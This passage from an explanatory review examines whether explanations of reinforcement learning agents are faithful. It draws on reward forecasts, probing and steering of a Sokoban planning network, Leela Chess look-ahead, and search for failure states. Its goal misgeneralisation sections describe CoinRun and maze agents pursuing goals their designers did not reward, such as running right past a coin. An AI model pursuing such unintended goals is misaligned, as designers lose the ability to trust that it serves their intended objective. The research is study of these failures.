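Step 2 has a proof, but the agent's choice depends only on the sum of each forecast, and many different forecasts have the same sum. Suppose the agent that prefers a key to a coin has the correct forecast [0, 0, 0, 0, 6.56, 0] for taking the key. If its network instead produced [0, 6.56, 0, 0, 0, 0], the chart would show the reward three steps too early, but the agent would still take the key. The timing of the rewards is what TRD adds, but it doesn't affect the choice once the network has produced its numbers. If the entries are accurate, the chart faithfully breaks down the total that the agent compares, but it doesn't show that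 the agent chose the key because the reward comes in four steps.

Step 3 holds for a DQN agent but not for a PPO agent, which uses its value estimate only in training. A PPO agent's actions can even conflict with its value estimate, as when the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues walked away from the spot with the highest estimated value.

Another problem with retraining is that the forecasts come from a new network. It is trained to make the same choices as the old one, but it could make them for different reasons. The same doubt applies to other methods that explain an opaque policy by training a readable one to imitate it. Saulières lists 34 such works, compared with 54 that make the policy readable from the start.

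Towers suggests replacing the original agent with the retrained one, in which case the objection no longer applies. This is a good answer for a team that hasn't released its agent yet, but it doesn't help someone investigating why an earlier agent caused an accident. It also doesn't explain how the network arrives at its forecasts.

### A puzzle game that punishes haste

Sequeira and Gervasio wrote in 2020 that a trained agent "does not explicitly reason about its future." This is clearly true of their Frogger agents, which looked up Q-values in a table. A deep network performs many steps of computation before each action, so it could reason about its future.

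The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have long suspected that an agent design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) plans ahead in this game. Its training is model-free, meaning it gets no model of the game for trying out moves. But it solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move.

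Behaviour like this could also come from good rules of thumb, and looking inside the network did not at first show whether it did. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained separate networks to predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban. For MuZero, an agent that searches ahead in a learned model of the game, access to its plan raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%. Access to internal activations helped moderately for both DRC and IMPALA, even though IMPALA shows no sign of planning. The activations might contain a plan, or might just be easier to learn from than the raw board.

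### Finding a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out to distinguish between these possibilities. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their DRC agent trained for 250 million steps on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs through them all three times before each action.

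They first looked for two kinds of information about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer can also be "never". To find this information they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. A probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score:

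$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and $w_k$ is the list of weights that the probe learns for answer $k$. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself.

The table gives each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Each score is averaged over the five possible answers, so the very common answer "never" doesn't dominate the result.

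| Input to the probe | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| The square as it appears on the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The comparison with the board somewhat favours the network, because a single square of the board contains little information about its surroundings. When the probes also received the eight neighbouring squares, the scores from the board rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below those from the network.

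Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes through the network, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Some early routes were impossible, and the network replaced them with longer ones that worked.

They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at its end. The agent needed no extra time to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, two squares long, and three extra steps when the corridor was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the network works back from the far end of the corridor.

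None of this proves that the agent uses the routes. To test that, the researchers changed them. They took levels with a short and a long way to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. While the agent played, they added the probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the activations for particular squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction to the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The next table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random weights of similar size for comparison.

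| | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's path: probe weights | Box's path: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than any forecast or clip provides, because changing what the probe reads changes the agent's behavior in the predicted direction over an entire game. But the random weights also worked quite often, and their results varied widely, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the short route.

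When the researchers removed a wall during a game, opening a shorter route, the agent sometimes switched to it but sometimes kept to its old plan.

### Reading the plan without probes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler description of the plan in another DRC agent. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, one for each of its 32 "channels", and 59 of the network's 96 channels directly hold future movements. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

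When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also found patterns in the network's weights that extend a route by one square, cancel routes that run into obstacles, and let the strongest route suppress the others. Four more networks with different random starting weights showed the same main patterns.

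Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the agent in 53.2% of attempts by changing the channels for its own movement, compared with 20.7% when they used a probe. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe can predict well even if some of the channels it relies on are the wrong ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found a case where an accurate reward forecast would suggest the wrong reason for a choice. The channels that hold the agent's plan do not record its length. Routes grow by only a few squares on each pass, so a short route usually connects first and suppresses the longer one. They used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Because each step in Sokoban carries a penalty of 0.1, a forecast would show fewer penalties for a short route, and a reader would conclude that the agent took it to avoid them.

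AI systems have since repeated part of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans. The teams had no access to the 2025 results or the web. Over three runs, they recovered 75.8% of the 11 main findings on average. They did best with probes but didn't find that the agent searches from both ends. The language models may have encountered the original paper in training, so this is not a fully independent check. However, other set-ups built on similar models recovered at most 19.2%, which suggests that memory alone doesn't explain the result.

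### Chess moves that the network finds and then rejects

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, uses a different kind of network. Its policy network can choose a move without any outside search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported that in many tactical positions the network represents later moves, and that these representations affect the move it chooses. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and of more than one line of play, though both depended strongly on the position.

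A network that looks ahead doesn't always act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer found the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

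The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they adjusted the activations in one late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously missed, but it also missed 129 that it had previously solved.

Leela's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the policy's chosen move in 97.0% of the puzzles. A forecast built on this estimate would therefore favor a move that the policy network doesn't play. The full engine uses both policy and value in a search, and with enough search it finds the winning moves. Whether the value estimate affects the choice of move can therefore depend on which version of the system is playing.

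### What the Sokoban result leaves open

Sequeira and Gervasio's statement is too general if it covers every trained agent. The word "explicitly" could exclude the DRC agent's plans in Sokoban, which are patterns of activation and not a written list of moves. But Sequeira and Gervasio also wrote that agents know at most that one action is preferable to another, and the DRC agent also stores a route that guides its actions.

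The result doesn't show that PPO agents plan, or that the DQN agents behind the TRD charts do. Sokoban and the DRC network suit this kind of planning unusually well. The boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search, every move has a predictable result, and the network's memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a small version of Pacman, and in a more ordinary type of network playing Sokoban. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

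For now, we can't assume that an explanation does or doesn't describe the agent itself. An agent with a readable plan could show it to users directly, and the MuZero result suggests that this would make its next moves much easier to predict. For other agents, a forecast or a clip may be the best explanation available, but it shouldn't be presented as proof that the agent thought through its decision.

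### Two goals that look the same

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the agent only in the situations where the explanation was produced, so it can miss faults that appear in new ones. The CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin had such a fault. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

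Suppose one agent seeks the coin, which earns a reward of 10, and another just runs right. Both take 20 steps to reach the end of a level.

| | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, coin at the end | Reaches the coin, reward of 10 at step 20 | Reaches the coin, reward of 10 at step 20 |
| New level, coin beside the path after 10 steps | Takes the coin, reward of 10 at step 10 | Runs past the coin, no reward |

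In training levels, the clips are identical. So are the rewards, which means that accurate forecasts of them are identical too. More clips don't help, as Bayes' rule shows. If τ is a recorded run, then:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{right} \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid \text{coin})}{P(\tau \mid \text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})}$$

Every training run is equally likely under either goal, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A viewer who starts out thinking the coin is nine times as likely to be the goal will still think so after a thousand clips. Rules for selecting clips don't help either, because the two agents also have the same rare states, uncertain choices and local maxima.

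Langosco and colleagues use a related calculation to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how likely a run is for an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it is for a policy without one. In a small grid, one policy missed the real goal and went to where the goal used to be. Its run was about eight million times as likely for an agent pursuing a goal as for a policy without one. Another policy, which got stuck, had only a 7% chance of being goal-directed. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is hard to draw up for a complex environment.

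Other agents have failed in similar ways to the one in CoinRun. In a maze where an agent had learned to fetch a yellow line, the researchers offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. In a clip from training, where keys were scarce, collecting them would have looked sensible.

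An agent that runs right may still collect slightly more of the moved coins than a baseline agent, but *CoinRun* suggests that this may be only because the agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely prevents the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Both remedies require a designer to suspect that the coin's position matters.

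An explanation could help a designer who suspects that the agent has learned the wrong goal. Since the CoinRun agent's value estimate did not depend on the coin, a reward forecast for the agent that runs right would probably still peak at step 20 in the new level in the table, although the coin is only 10 steps away. That mismatch would point to the wrong goal, but it would not appear in a forecast from a training level.

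### Looking for states where the agent fails

The simplest way to improve coverage is to change something that stayed fixed in training. If an agent collects about 59% of moved coins, as in *CoinRun*, it has about a 93% chance of missing at least one in five levels with moved coins (1 − 0.59⁵ ≈ 0.93). Such changes can also distinguish between competing explanations of a fault, as the passable wall in *CoinRun* did with "run right" and "go to the wall".

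Knowing how an agent works can help researchers choose which situations to test. Bush and colleagues knew that the Sokoban agent needs time to extend its plan back along a corridor, so they designed 200 levels in which pushing a box too early is a mistake. The agent solved most of these levels when given extra time, but none without it. A summary of the agent's ordinary games might never have included such a level.

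When the right answers are already known, a computer can search for an agent's failures. Sandmann and colleagues started from a public database of chess puzzles, each with one clearly best line, and kept the ones the network got wrong. This method finds failures that can't be detected from the network's final choice, but few tasks have so many solved examples.

Other methods generate new states. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2020), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a generative model on an environment's screens, so that it can turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture $G(z)$. They then adjust the numbers until the agent's response to the picture meets a chosen target. To look for situations that the agent rates as hopeless, for instance, the search would solve:

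$$\min_z V(G(z))$$

Here $V$ is the agent's estimate of the state value. Other targets include states where a particular action is necessary, or where the stakes are very high. They applied the method to Atari games and a driving simulator. Bush and colleagues group it with Sequeira and Gervasio's work as a way of explaining agents by example. Unlike a recorded summary, which can show only what has happened, the method may generate states that the agent has never encountered.

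This kind of search also has limits. A generated picture may show something that can't occur in the game. A model trained only on images of coins beside the end wall is unlikely to draw a coin anywhere else. A search guided by the agent's own estimates will tend to miss failures that those estimates don't reflect. In CoinRun, for example, a search for low values would not favour levels where the agent neglects the coin. Measures of familiarity could direct the search towards unusual states, but they may not detect an object as small as a coin.

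A search can avoid this dependence on the agent's estimates by running the agent in a simulator and keeping the levels where it earns the lowest actual reward. The search still covers only the variations its designer allows. Because it keeps only the worst cases, its results also make the agent seem to fail more often than it does. Anyone who shows these failures to users should therefore also report how often they occur in the conditions where the agent will be used.
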